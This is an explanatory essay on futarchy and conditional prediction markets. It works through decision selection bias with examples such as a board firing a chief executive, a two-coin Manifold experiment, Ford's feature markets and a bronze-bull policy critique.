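Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company has bad news that only its directors know. Its shares will be worth $100 in a year if it has bad news and $200 if it doesn't. Firing the chief executive adds $10 in either case, because the likely successor is slightly better. The board tends to blame the chief executive for bad news, so the chance of a firing is 90 percent if there is bad news and 10 percent if there isn't.

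| What happens | Chance | Share price in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news, fired | 18% | $110 |
| Bad news, kept | 2% | $100 |
| No bad news, fired | 8% | $210 |
| No bad news, kept | 72% | $200 |

Firing the chief executive raises the average share price by $10, from $180 if the board never fired to $190 if it always did. The board fires in 26 percent of cases, and the average share price in those cases is (18 × $110 + 8 × $210)/26, or $140.77. It keeps the chief executive in the other 74 percent, where the average is (2 × $100 + 72 × $200)/74, or $197.30. A director who compares these two prices will wrongly conclude that firing lowers the share price by more than $56.

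Bad news accounts for the difference. There is bad news in 69 percent of firings but only 3 percent of decisions to keep the chief executive, and it reduces the value of a share by $100. That lowers the "fired" price by $66.53 relative to the "kept" price, and the successor adds back only $10. The successor would have to add more than $66.53 a share for the "fired" price to be higher.

Even traders who understand all this have no reason to change the prices, because both conditional prices are correct, as in the vitamin D example. The "fired" contract would be worth $190 if the board always fired the chief executive, but a trader who bought it at that price would lose $49 on average whenever the firing happened and get a refund otherwise.

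Even a much weaker link between bad cases and firing can reverse the advice. If the board fires the chief executive in 20 percent of bad cases and 10 percent of good ones, the "fired" price is about $5 below the "kept" price. The gap equals the true $10 gain from firing only when the board is equally likely to fire in both cases. Hanson's original single-market version has the same fault. In the main example, the ordinary share price would be $182.60, about $42 above the "fired" price.

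GiveWell's notes describe Hanson's plan to test the markets by comparing companies that made the choice the prices favored with companies that didn't. Better results in the first group would show that the prices held valuable information. In the example, the prices favor keeping the chief executive at every company. Shares would end up averaging $197 at companies that kept their chief executives and $141 at companies that fired them, so the test would confirm advice that is wrong by $66. Hanson also imagined that shareholders might eventually sue directors who ignored the prices. Here they would be suing boards that had added $10 a share by firing the chief executive.

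### Reverse causation, common causes and private knowledge

The blogger Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional prices have the same weaknesses as observational studies. The simplest is reverse causation. Suppose a recession hurts a company's sales, its share price falls, and the board fires the chief executive in response. Low share prices will then accompany firings that didn't cause them. Timing the bet carefully solves this. If traders bet on the share price two years from now, conditional on a firing next month, the later price cannot have caused the firing.

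Even though the firing comes before the later share price, a common cause can still affect both, just as healthy city finances led to both the tram and the road repairs. Dynomight imagines a terrible chief executive at a company that a billionaire has just bought. The billionaire is rumored to hate the chief executive and to be planning to fire them, then run the company into the ground out of spite. A firing next month would make the rumor more believable, so traders pay less for the "fired" contract even though they all think the chief executive should go.

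Dynomight also gives a hypothetical version set at Tesla, with Elon Musk as chief executive and Robyn Denholm as chair of the board. Traders think a replacement would do slightly better than Musk, but they have heard that Denholm may want to destroy him. If she fired him, she would probably also hurt him in other ways, such as damaging Tesla to reduce his wealth. The "fired" price would be low because of those other actions.

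In the Tesla story and the worked example, the common cause is something the decision-maker knows and the traders don't. It is a fact about the company in one case and the chair's intentions in the other. A common cause that everybody knows doesn't distort the comparison, because both prices already include it. The contracts would cost $110 and $100 if the company announced its bad news before trading began, and $210 and $200 if it announced that there was none. Either way, the board would see the correct $10 gain.

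Real prices are often open to both readings. In 2022 people bet play money on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Traders put the chance at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it didn't. A no-fly zone might have caused a war by bringing NATO and Russian planes into combat. It might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to take other dangerous steps, such as sending tanks. Dynomight thinks the first reading is probably right, but the two numbers are compatible with either.

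Wolfers and Zitzewitz had raised the same problem in 2006, in their chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets*, with evidence of how large the error can be. During the 2004 US presidential campaign, the S&P 500 index rose and fell with the price of a contract on George W. Bush's reelection. Several commentators inferred that his victory would raise share prices by about 20 percent. But bad economic news was lowering both share prices and Bush's chances. On election night, leaked exit polls and then the actual results moved the contract sharply for reasons that had little to do with the economy, and the index moved with it. Those movements implied an effect of 2.5 to 4 percent, so the commentators' figure was five to eight times too large.

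### An election and a nuclear attack

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), a post by Anders_H on the web forum LessWrong, gives a more general statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical 2016 election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Voters want to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea, so they set up a market to learn whether electing Clinton would make one more likely. A rebellion might also overthrow the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. The example assumes that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that the choice of president has no effect on the attack in any of them.

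| State | Does Kim fall? | Election winner | Nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

If someone could install either candidate by force, the chance of an attack would be two in seven whichever one they chose. But Clinton wins in three of the seven equally likely scenarios and Bush wins in four, with one attack in each group. The conditional prices of an attack are therefore 33 cents if Clinton wins and 25 cents if Bush wins. Voters who follow these prices will elect Bush and be no safer. The prices differ because Kim's survival makes an attack possible and also raises Clinton's chance of winning from one in three to one in two.

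Everyone in this story has the same information, so the bias doesn't require a decision-maker with private information. One reader correctly objected that the conditional prices would be equal if people knew Kim's fate before the election. Anders_H replied that the error affects people who trade before Kim's fate is settled, when the election comes after it. So the bias can come from information that doesn't exist when people trade, as long as it arrives in time to affect the choice.

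Separate markets for each possible fate of Kim would solve the problem in this example. The chance of an attack if someone installs Clinton is P(attack | Clinton, Kim survives) × P(Kim survives) + P(attack | Clinton, Kim falls) × P(Kim falls), which is 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7, or 2/7. The same calculation for Bush gives 2/7. But each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of markets. Ten factors would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and all but one of the 2,048 would end in refunds. Traders might also disagree about which factors matter, or discover a new one after trading has begun.

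Dynomight considers the same approach for chief executives, with separate markets for a recession and no recession, and advises against it. The designer would have to include everything that affects both the firing and the share price, and leave out anything the firing affects. A fall in staff morale, for example, might be a reason for the firing or a result of it.

A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, suggested betting on what the share price would be if the chief executive died. Sudden deaths have little to do with hidden bad news, so in the worked example this contract would cost $190, the right share price under the successor. But the chance of a death in a given year is perhaps one in a hundred, so almost every bet would be refunded and few people would bother to trade. Anyone who had bought the contract for less than it was worth would also profit from the death, the kind of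 incentive the 1774 Act was meant to prevent.

### What Hanson's cures remove

Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. In a 2025 reply to an experiment with bets on two coins, he described it as a sequence in which traders set a price, then information emerges, then someone uses that information to decide. *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a board that knows what the shares would be worth under either choice and always picks the better one. Traders value each contract, "fired" or "kept," by averaging over only the cases in which that choice is better. In the case Hanson drew, which he designed to be as bad as possible, the prices favor keeping the chief executive although firing is better on average.

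He thinks such cases are rare because the advice holds under most of the other assumptions he tried. But that depends on how boards behave. If they choose with perfect judgment, reversals may well be rare. If they fire mostly when things are going badly, as in the worked example, even a weak tendency to do so can reverse the advice. Both sets of numbers are invented, so they don't show how often this would happen at real companies.

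Hanson proposed two cures in the slides of a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, and published them in 2006. The first is to let people who have access to the decision-maker's information trade. Suppose a director knows of bad news that makes the "fired" contract, priced at $141, worth $110, and the "kept" contract, priced at $197, worth $100. The director sells both. If directors sell until the prices fall to $110 and $100, private knowledge no longer biases the prices the board sees.

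The second sale is much less attractive than it looks, because the board keeps the chief executive in only 10 percent of bad cases and the bet will probably be refunded. The director's expected profit is about $10 a share, compared with $28 for selling the "fired" contract. Insiders therefore have the least reason to correct the price of the choice they least expect the board to make, even though the board most needs that price if it is to change its mind.

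The trades would also tell competitors and lenders that something was wrong, and many of them would be illegal. Hanson argues in a paper on insider trading that the current laws "present a substantial barrier" to the wider use of prediction markets. The company could instead publish the information, which would have the same effect on prices without insiders having to trade. But a board that could safely publish its secrets would have less need for insider trading, and a chair with a private grudge won't disclose it.

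The second solution is for the board to announce when it will decide and to use the prices from just before then. Suppose nobody, including the board, knows about the bad news until the company's accounts come out on February 15, and the board meets on March 1. In January, the price is $141 if the chief executive is fired and $197 if kept, because traders expect the accounts to influence the board. On February 28, those prices are $110 and $100 if the news is bad, or $210 and $200 if it is good. The announcement removes the bias from information that emerges between the trading and the decision, which was the problem in Anders_H's election. It doesn't remove the bias from information that only the directors have on February 28.

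The date must also be final, and a decision to keep a chief executive seldom is. As FutureSearch notes, a board that keeps someone at one meeting can fire them at the next. If traders expect that to happen, the two contracts are bets on nearly the same future, and their prices will be close together even if firing matters a great deal. Hanson suggests handling such cases with a fresh set of markets before each possible decision, including one for waiting. For a board that meets every month, this would mean three markets a month, each with its own need for traders. (Hanson also accepts that occasional random decisions would remove the bias.)

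### A director who trades and then decides

Letting decision-makers trade creates a new problem because they can choose the option they have bet on. Suppose the successor is worse, so that firing lowers the share price by $10, and the "fired" contract now costs about $121. The chair knows there is no bad news, so the shares will be worth $190 after a firing and $200 without one. The chair buys 10,000 "fired" contracts at an average of $155, raising their price to $190, and a few "kept" contracts, raising their price from $197 to $200.

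Both prices are now correct, and they show the board that it should keep the chief executive. But if it does, the chair only gets a refund on the "fired" contracts, whereas if it fires the chief executive, the chair makes $350,000. The chair therefore has an incentive to ignore the accurate advice that these trades produced. This profit is possible because boards rarely fire a chief executive without bad news, so the "fired" contract was priced far too low for someone who knew the news was good. Letting insiders trade corrects the selection bias, but it pays them most when they do something unexpected.

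A chair who owned more than 35,000 of the company's shares would lose more on them than the bet paid, so an exchange could limit each director's bets in proportion to their shareholding. Alternatively, the board could bar the people who vote on the firing from trading but let their advisers trade. This would keep some of the information in the market, but it may also encourage the advisers to recommend whatever pays them. Hanson's 2002 slides list moral hazard among the subjects for "some other talk."

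The chief executive has a reason to push the "fired" price down. GiveWell reports that Hanson expects other investors to bet against the executive, the usual answer to price manipulation, but refunds weaken this defense. Suppose the executive sells "fired" contracts until the price drops from $190 to $140, and this convinces the board to keep the executive. Those trades are all refunded, so the executive loses nothing and the investors who bought the underpriced contracts earn nothing. The executive loses money only if the board fires them anyway.

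### Asking a forecaster instead

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, uses an AI system instead of a market to forecast what would happen if the board made each choice. In September 2026 it forecast eight companies' share prices in August 2029, with dividends reinvested, if the board kept or replaced the chief executive. Replacing the chief executive lowered the middle forecast for all eight, from $430 to $320 for Tesla and from $271 to $248 for Boeing. Replacing Musk made almost no difference to Tesla's forecast earnings, so the difference in price apparently comes from investors paying extra for having him.

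When FutureSearch repeated its earnings forecasts, the gap pointed the same way in 15 of 16 results. This shows that the system is consistent, but a system that kept making the same mistake would be consistent too. The results also depended on how the question was worded. In an earlier version, which named a willing successor at each company, FutureSearch found replacements that added value at several of them. The forecaster doesn't know what the directors know, though a board that used the product could supply that information. In 2029, only one of the two forecasts for each company can be checked against what happened, because the company will have either kept its chief executive or not.

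### Ford's markets on car features

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) describes markets at Ford in which employees in marketing, engineering and design bet on whether a proposed car feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group at a stated price. Ford showed every feature to focus groups, however traders had bet on it, and combined the focus group results with the betting prices to judge each feature. Since no bet ended in a refund, traders did not have to consider what a decision to go ahead with a feature would reveal. If Ford had settled the bets on eventual sales, only bets on the features it launched would have counted, and selection bias could have returned.

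The prices were still far too high. Features trading below about 70 cents reached the required level of interest much less often than their prices implied, and those with mixed support among employees appear never to have reached it. Refunds cannot explain this, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz consider other causes. Ford used Hanson's automated market maker and started every feature at 50 cents, so an unpopular feature with few trades might have stayed near that price. The pull toward 50 cents was strongest in the first 25 trades, but it continued afterwards and also affected features with many buyers and sellers.

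Some people may prefer buying to selling. At Ford a trader could express optimism only by buying and pessimism only by selling, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether traders liked buying or believed customers would like the features. The third possibility is that employees were sincerely optimistic or wanted managers to see a high price for a favorite project.

Google's internal markets, which the same paper covers, offer some evidence on that last distinction. Optimism was strongest in bets on whether projects would finish on schedule, and people working on a project, along with their friends, were especially likely to take the optimistic side. This could be strategy or overconfidence. But on days when Google's shares rose 2 percent, prices of good outcomes also rose by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with an average day, and the effect soon faded, which mood explains better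 than strategy does. Nobody has run the same test on Ford's feature markets, where most of the trading took place on a few days.

Ford's feature data cover only 15 days. The company then changed the rules so that bets paid according to the final market price, which rewarded traders for guessing one another's bets and made the prices useless as a check on focus groups. The earlier feature markets might have improved with time, as Ford's markets on weekly car sales did. The sales markets had a mean squared error 25 percent lower than the company's expert forecasts, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the published paper's summary, which attributes an optimism bias only to Google. The finding about Ford's features comes from the 2013 draft.

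Ford acted on some of the results, abandoning the vacuum after tepid interest in the market and a bike carrier after "extremely low trading," according to InternetNews' *Ford taps cloud based prediction market*. If the prices of middling features were too high, a low price was probably a safe reason to drop one, and the costly mistakes would have come from developing features that traded at 60 cents. But "extremely low trading" could also mean that hardly anyone had bet on the bike carrier, which by Hanson's 1996 rule would have been no signal.

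## The two-coin experiment of 2025

In June 2025, Dynomight, who had been arguing since 2022 that conditional prices don't measure the effects of a choice, published a thought experiment about two coins. That summer, a Manifold user named Bolton Bailey turned it into a market, which tested how refunds affect prices when everyone knows the odds in advance.

Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it is always heads and a 41 percent chance that it is always tails. Traders could buy a contract on either coin that paid $1 of play money if it landed heads. Under the other rules, which Hanson quotes, Bailey would reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the market closed, then flip only the coin with the higher closing price and refund all bets on the other.

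The coins stand for two policies, and heads stands for a good result. Someone who has to choose before learning B's type should choose A, which is one percentage point more likely to land heads. Prices of 60 cents for A and 59 cents for B would have guided that choice correctly.

### The break-even price of coin B

Suppose Ana buys a contract on coin B at price p, before anyone knows B's type. There is a 59 percent chance that B always lands heads, in which case its price passes A's after the reveal, Bailey flips it, and Ana gains 1 − p. There is a 41 percent chance that B always lands tails, in which case other traders will sell B after the reveal. With probability k, B's price then falls below A's and Ana gets her money back. Otherwise, Bailey flips B and Ana loses p.

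Her expected profit is therefore 0.59(1 − p) − 0.41(1 − k)p. It is zero when p = 0.59/(1 − 0.41k).

| k, the chance of a refund if B always lands tails | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 cents |
| 4% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1 |

In this table, a contract on B is worth more than A's 60 cents once k is above about 4 percent, so traders would put the worse coin first even if they expected almost nobody to react to the reveal.

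None of these traders is making a mistake. If k is 84 percent, B will land heads 90 percent of the times Bailey flips it, because Bailey will rarely flip it when it can only land tails. That is the conditional probability, but a person choosing between the coins needs the causal probability, which is still 59 percent.

Before the two-coin experiment, Dynomight gave an example with one coin, which has an estimated 40 percent chance of landing heads. A contract on heads counts only if a laser scan and a computer simulation find that heads is more likely than tails. Otherwise the buyer gets a refund. Dynomight's formula values the refund at 50 cents, but a commenter pointed out that this can't be right, since a refund only returns what the buyer paid. Correcting the formula makes the bias larger. If the coin is equally likely to have a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of heads, the contract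 counts only in the second case, so it is worth 60 cents, while Dynomight's formula gives 55.

### What the traders did

Coin B rose quickly to 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user, apparently Quroe, thought that derivative markets, whose payouts depend on other markets, might close the gap between the coins. Quroe opened a pair of markets called "Futarchy's Fundamental Fix", which drew 13 traders for coin A and 14 for coin B. The gap in the main market remained, but by the close, a day after the reveal, the prices were in the right order.

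If 90 cents was the break-even price, traders saw a 16 percent chance that B would stay above A after everyone knew B could only land tails. Hanson instead assumes that the crowd is equally likely to pick the wrong coin whichever type B is, in which case a price of 90 cents implies an error rate of about 14 percent. Both figures seem high for a mistake that anyone could correct in a minute.

One reason may be that correcting the price pays badly. Suppose B can only land tails but still trades at 90 cents. If Ben sells it until its price drops below A's, Bailey refunds the bets on B and Ben earns nothing. He makes money only if B's price stays above A's and Bailey flips B. Selling carries no risk for him either, so somebody would probably do it, but a buyer could reasonably worry that nobody would. Traders may instead have thought k was close to 1 but stopped buying at 90 cents because the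 most they could still win was 10 cents of play money. In that case 0.84 is an underestimate.

One run is enough to show that traders who know the odds can price a worse option far above a better one. The evidence is the price before the reveal, so it doesn't matter how either coin landed. But it can't show how common the problem is, or whether people would have paid 90 cents in real money. Some of the traders had presumably read the argument for bidding B up, so they may have behaved more as the theory predicts than other people would.

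Bailey's design also made a high price more likely. In Dynomight's original story, nobody announces B's type, and traders only suspect that others might work it out during a week of betting. Bailey instead scheduled a reveal, which pushed k toward 1. A second run without the reveal would have tested the original claim better.

Flipping B when it always lands heads, and otherwise flipping A, produces heads 83.6 percent of the time, far more often than always flipping A. However, the prices can mislead someone who acts on them before the reveal. Choosing B the day before would have lowered the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If B had only a 30 percent chance of being the heads coin and k were still 84 percent, B would trade at 73 cents, and a person who chose B because of that price would be half as likely to get heads as with A.

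### Why a different payout doesn't help

Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can make traders bid their true estimates if bets on a rejected option are refunded. In the theorem, a trader pays x, the market closes at price y, and the outcome z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The trader receives f(x, y, z), where the designer can choose any function f that pays back x when y is below a threshold c.

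Suppose the threshold is 60 cents. Ana and Ben both think there is a 59 percent chance that the coin's price will close above it, and that the coin will certainly land heads if it does. They disagree about what the coin would do in the other 41 percent of cases. Ana thinks it would always land tails, so her estimate of the chance of heads is 59 percent. Ben thinks it would land heads half the time, so his estimate is 79.5 percent. Both get their money back in those cases, so they expect the same winnings under any payout rule and will pay the same price for the contract. No rule can therefore make both of them bid their own estimates.

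The proof relies on the refund, which makes the payout independent of z whenever the price closes below c. The general version covers any two beliefs that agree on how likely the market is to close above the threshold and on the joint distribution of price and outcome when it does. Dynomight first required agreement only on the average outcome in those cases, which was too weak because a payout can depend on more than the average. Dynomight credits Baram Sosis with the correction.

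A commenter on LessWrong objected that decision markets usually have no fixed threshold, since an option wins by beating the price of another option. Dynomight replied that the same proof works if the threshold c is random. The commenter then argued that the second market supplies the missing information, because it prices what happens when the first one refunds its traders. In those cases only coin A is flipped, so the second market prices how A lands, and neither market pays anyone for knowing how B would have landed.

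The theorem concerns exact estimates, so it leaves open how often the better option still gets the higher price. Honest bidding is also still best if traders expect to learn nothing about the coin from the closing price, because the cases in which their bets count are then no different from the rest. There would be little point in running such a market, though. The theorem also doesn't cover designs without a guaranteed refund, such as Ford's focus groups or a rule that sometimes picks a coin at random.

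In *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), Bailey later proposed getting rid of refunds. A single market would sell four contracts, one for each combination of a coin and a result, and only the contract for the combination that occurred would pay. With refunds, if a trader buys 100 contracts at 50 cents and sells them at 75, the platform can't let the trader withdraw the $25 profit, because it has to take the money back if the condition fails. With four contracts, traders could sell at any time without this restriction. One of Bailey's readers added that manipulators would face more risk, because no bet would ever be undone.

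This design doesn't remove the selection bias. Before the reveal, a contract on "B flipped and heads" is worth 59 cents. One on "B flipped and tails" is worth 0.41(1 − k) dollars, or 6.6 cents if k is 84 percent. The conditional price of heads is the first price divided by the sum of both, 59/65.6, which is again 90 cents. Traders can now also see a price for the decision, but no contract pays on how B would have landed if Bailey had flipped A.

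### Prices at the close

The prices were right when the market closed, so a defender of decision markets can say that earlier prices should be ignored. Dynomight accepts that the bad incentive may disappear before the close but answers that "earlier market prices won't work properly for sharing information." This is a serious problem because traders learn from one another through the price. Someone who sees B at 90 cents can't tell whether other traders have discovered something or are just relying on refunds.

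Dynomight also described a version in which the price can still be wrong at the close. Every day, the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once, if it is 2, the organizer reveals B's type, and any other number changes nothing. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so if B can only land tails, traders have a 50 percent chance of finding out in time. With k at 0.5, half of all runs therefore close with B at 74 cents and A at 60, and the organizer flips B, the worse coin.

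The organizer again loses one percentage point by this mistake, but the loss can be much larger. If B had a 45 percent chance of being the heads coin, the same formula would price it at 62 cents, and the organizer would flip it instead of A, giving up 15 points. Markets don't usually end by daily lottery, but many real decisions have an uncertain date. For example, a board may have to act this month because a bank calls in a loan, or it may have time to wait for the accounts.

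### Bids that would trigger the choice

Another commenter on LessWrong argued that the bias fades for bids that could trigger the flip. Suppose a trader thinks a coin has a 40 percent chance of heads, and the coin will be flipped only if the price closes above 50 cents. Buying at 45 cents is safe, because the coin won't be flipped unless someone with better information pushes the price higher. Buying from 49 cents to 51 is risky because the trader's own purchase may cause the flip. The commenter argued that someone who accidentally bids the price up to 51 cents five minutes before the close should sell, rather than conclude that somebody must have discovered good news about the coin. On this view, the prices of rejected options may be too high, but nobody will push a bad option into first place.

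The argument is right about the last few minutes of a market when no new information is about to arrive. A trader who pushes coin B from 59 cents to 61 at that point pays 61 cents for something worth 59. But Bailey's traders bid the price past 60 cents before the reveal, when any bids that triggered a flip would also give everyone a day to react to the news.

In the version with the daily draw, the argument fails even for bids that might trigger the flip. Suppose B is above A and a trader buys B at 65 cents. If the market closes first, the trader loses 6 cents on average, because B lands heads 59 percent of the time. If the reveal comes first, the trader has a 59 percent chance of gaining 35 cents and otherwise gets a refund, for an average gain of about 21 cents. The bid earns about 7 cents on average, so traders will keep buying even though they know the organizer may flip B as a result.

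Dynomight granted that a trader who knows they will bid last has a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final second. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson advises measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying extra for information just before it begins, so that traders don't hold their news back. This would partly address the worry, but the extra payment would have to be worth more to traders than the profit from surprising the market at the end.

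### Price, information, decision

Hanson agrees that both versions of the coin market produce badly biased prices and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. He again attributes the bias to the order of price, information and decision. If no information can arrive between the price and the decision, traders can learn nothing about the coin from a refund, and the bias disappears. The LessWrong commenter's argument works under the same condition.

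For an uncertain date, his remedy is to open a new set of markets before each possible decision. In the version with the daily draw, traders would bet each day on flipping A now, flipping B now, or waiting. While B's type is secret, A is worth 60 cents and B is worth 59, because no news can come between the price and the flip. If the organizer waits, the close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. The chance of heads is 60 percent if the close comes first, since the organizer then flips A, and 83.6 percent if the reveal does, so waiting is worth about 72 cents. An organizer who follows the prices would correctly wait, and would correctly flip A if the draw forces a choice.

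This solves the coin problem but leads to many more refunds. On a typical day there is only a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer has to flip a coin. A trader who corrects the price of B when it is 15 cents too high therefore makes an average of half a cent per contract, and gets a refund 29 times out of 30. Bets on waiting do count, but they pay only after the final flip, an average of 30 days away, and their value depends on how good the decisions based on later markets are. A government that mostly waits would have well-informed prices for waiting but poorly informed prices for acting, which are the ones it needs on the day it acts.

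Repeated markets also can't correct for information that the decision-maker has and the traders don't, such as bad accounts that a board has seen. Hanson relies on letting insiders trade to address this problem.

### Whether the coins are a fair test

The newsletter article argues that people shouldn't abandon futarchy over a market that someone built to fail, just as they don't abandon representative government over gerrymandering. In its example of gerrymandering, 60 percent of voters prefer one party, but the other wins six of ten districts because of how the voters are spread among them. The article lists three artificial features of the experiment: traders know the exact odds, one option's secret comes out before the market closes, and the market's own price determines the winner.

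Only the second feature is essential, and it is common because governments and companies regularly learn things between a forecast and a decision. The first isn't essential because the break-even formula works equally well if 59 percent is a rough guess. The third isn't either, since the board in the earlier example made its own decision and the bias still reached $66 a share. The comparison to gerrymandering also leaves out that anyone can detect gerrymandering by adding up the votes, whereas someone who saw only a price of 90 cents couldn't tell how much of it came from refunds.

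The article describes a second experiment in which futarchy did better. The Manifold user Tumbles played a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against the site. In each round, Tumbles locked in a move and then opened three conditional markets, one for each of the site's possible moves. The move with the highest price became the site's move, and bets on it paid out if the site won the match. Tumbles could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of a round. The site won 4–3.

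According to the article, this was probably not a meaningful test. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so the score is weak evidence of whether the prices were any good. The match also avoided the problem in the coin market, because Tumbles had chosen a move before anyone could bet on it, and no announcement came between the closing price and the site's move.

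## The bronze bull: letting the market make the decision

Another remedy Hanson proposes in *Decision Selection Bias* is to let the market make the decision, so that the choice can't rest on information that the prices lack.

A critic of futarchy replies that a market can create the bias on its own, through what traders believe an approval would mean. The critic's example is a proposal for a bronze bull in Times Square, a monument to prosperity ten times taller than the one near Wall Street. Tourism wouldn't cover its half-billion-dollar cost, so it would do slightly more harm than good. But traders may think that only a country in good shape would approve it. They then expect higher welfare if the market approves the bull than if it rejects it, so the market approves it.

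### The statue and the bailout

Suppose a contract pays $1 for each point on a national welfare index. Without the bull, the index will be 100 in good times and 90 in bad times, which are equally likely. Building the bull lowers it by 0.1 in either case. Traders believe that the market approves such monuments 80 percent of the time in good times and 20 percent of the time in bad times. Approval therefore implies an 80 percent chance of good times, so a contract conditional on approval is worth 0.8 × $99.90 + 0.2 × $89.90, or $97.90. A contract conditional on rejection is worth $92.

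The critic's opposite example is a bailout that the government could pass before a possible crisis. If it adds 4 points of welfare in bad times and subtracts 1 point in good times, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of good times is below 80 percent. But traders take approval as a sign that a crisis is coming, which lowers their estimate of welfare by more than the bailout's benefits raise it.

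| | Bronze bull | Bailout |
|---|---|---|
| True average effect on the index | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Believed chance of approval in good times | 80% | 20% |
| Believed chance of approval in bad times | 20% | 80% |
| Price conditional on approval | $97.90 | $95 |
| Price conditional on rejection | $92 | $98 |
| What the market chooses | Approve | Reject |

The gap between the two prices is the policy's average effect in the cases where the market approves it, plus the value of what approval signals about whether times are good or bad. The second part equals the difference in value between good and bad times multiplied by [P(good | approved) − P(good | rejected)]. For the bull, the effect is −10 cents and the signal is worth $6. Even if traders believed the chance of approval was 51 percent in good times and 49 percent in bad times, the signal would be worth 20 cents, and the market would still approve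 the bull.

The signal shrinks when traders already know whether times are good. If they are 95 percent sure of good times, the signal falls from $6 to about $1.60. The critic concludes that the bias is worst when information is scattered among many people, which is when a market should be most useful.

### Futarchy and evidential decision theory

Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Oesterheld used Newcomb's problem, where the two theories disagree. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A nearly infallible predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both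 boxes gets you $1,000 more, but people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million. A conditional market would price "one box" near $1 million and "both boxes" at not much more than $1,000, so futarchy would choose one box.

Many philosophers defend evidential decision theory, so a supporter of futarchy could accept the label. The critic answers that public policy is about effects, and that medicine relies on randomized trials for the same reason. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* limits its conclusion to agents who follow causal decision theory.

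But evidential decision theory doesn't clearly favor the statue either. Approving it is evidence of a good economy only to someone who doesn't already know how the economy is doing. For someone who knows times are good, the choice is between 99.9 with the statue and 100 without it. Futarchy approves the statue because traders treat the decision as evidence about the economy.

### Whether traders would correct the price

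A market that decides by price may not produce the link between approval and good times that the critic assumes. At the prices in the table, the market approves the bull every time, in good times and bad. Approval is then no evidence of good times, and the contract that costs $97.90 is worth $94.90. Traders can sell it for an average profit of $3, so its price will fall.

The rejection contract can stay at $92, because the market always approves the bull and refunds every bet on rejection. The statue therefore still wins, by $94.90 to $92. Nobody sees what would have happened after a rejection, so traders can keep believing that it would have meant bad times. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, in which an arbitrary belief lasts because people act on it.

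Suppose Ana realizes that the belief is baseless. If she buys a few rejection contracts at $92, she only gets her money back. But if she can afford to push their price above $94.90, the market rejects the bull and her contracts are worth $95 on average. She paid about $93.50 for each, so she makes an average of about $1.50 per contract. The critic's claim that an informed trader has nothing to exploit is therefore true only of traders too small to change the decision.

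Ana's plan is riskier if other traders may have private news. The market might then reject the bull because those traders have learned that times are bad, in which case her contracts would be worth only $90. If she pays $93, she needs at least 60 percent of rejections to carry no such news to break even. So the critic's case is strongest when information is scattered, as the critic argues, but for a different reason. Scattered information makes traders who could correct the price afraid to do so.

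The critic also claims that informed traders benefit from the belief because it tells them which market to bet in, so that less of their money ends up refunded. In the example this is wrong. Suppose Ana learns that times will be bad and sells rejection contracts at $92. Each is worth $90, and the chance that the bet counts is 80 percent, so she expects to make $1.60. Without the belief, the contract would cost $95 and count half the time, and she would expect $2.50. The belief costs her money because the prices already contain much of what she knows. Her sales also lower the price of rejection, which makes approval more likely in bad times and so weakens the link. (Good news works the other way, since buying approval contracts makes approval more likely.)

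*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives another reason why informed traders may not help. It concerns crypto projects that pass a proposal if their token would be worth at least 2 percent more with it than without it. A trader who thinks a proposal is bad can still buy the token conditional on its passing at 99 cents and place an order to sell at $1.02, near the price at which it passes. The trader makes 3 cents if the price climbs that far and gets a refund if the proposal fails. The trader loses only if the proposal passes because the token's price conditional on failure has dropped. This trade pushes up the token's price conditional on the bad proposal passing.

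The post also describes a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million to the token's holders if it includes a promotion with a major exchange and $100,000 if it doesn't. The chance of the promotion is 20 percent, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. Each $300,000 of value moves the token's price by 1 percent. If traders will learn whether the campaign includes the promotion, and it will pass only if it does, the token conditional on passing is worth $1.02, just enough to pass, even before anyone knows about the promotion. A decision made then would approve a campaign that loses money on average.

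The post acknowledges that mistaken approvals lower the price but argues that it can stay high enough. In the post's own example it can't, because $1.02 is the price when no bad campaign is approved, and approving even one would put it below the 2 percent hurdle. Without the hurdle, up to 30 percent of the bad campaigns could pass before the price dropped to $1. Even then the project would not lose money on average, because the good campaigns would make up for the bad ones. That reassurance doesn't apply to the bull, because its price is high due to the economy, which the statue does nothing to improve.

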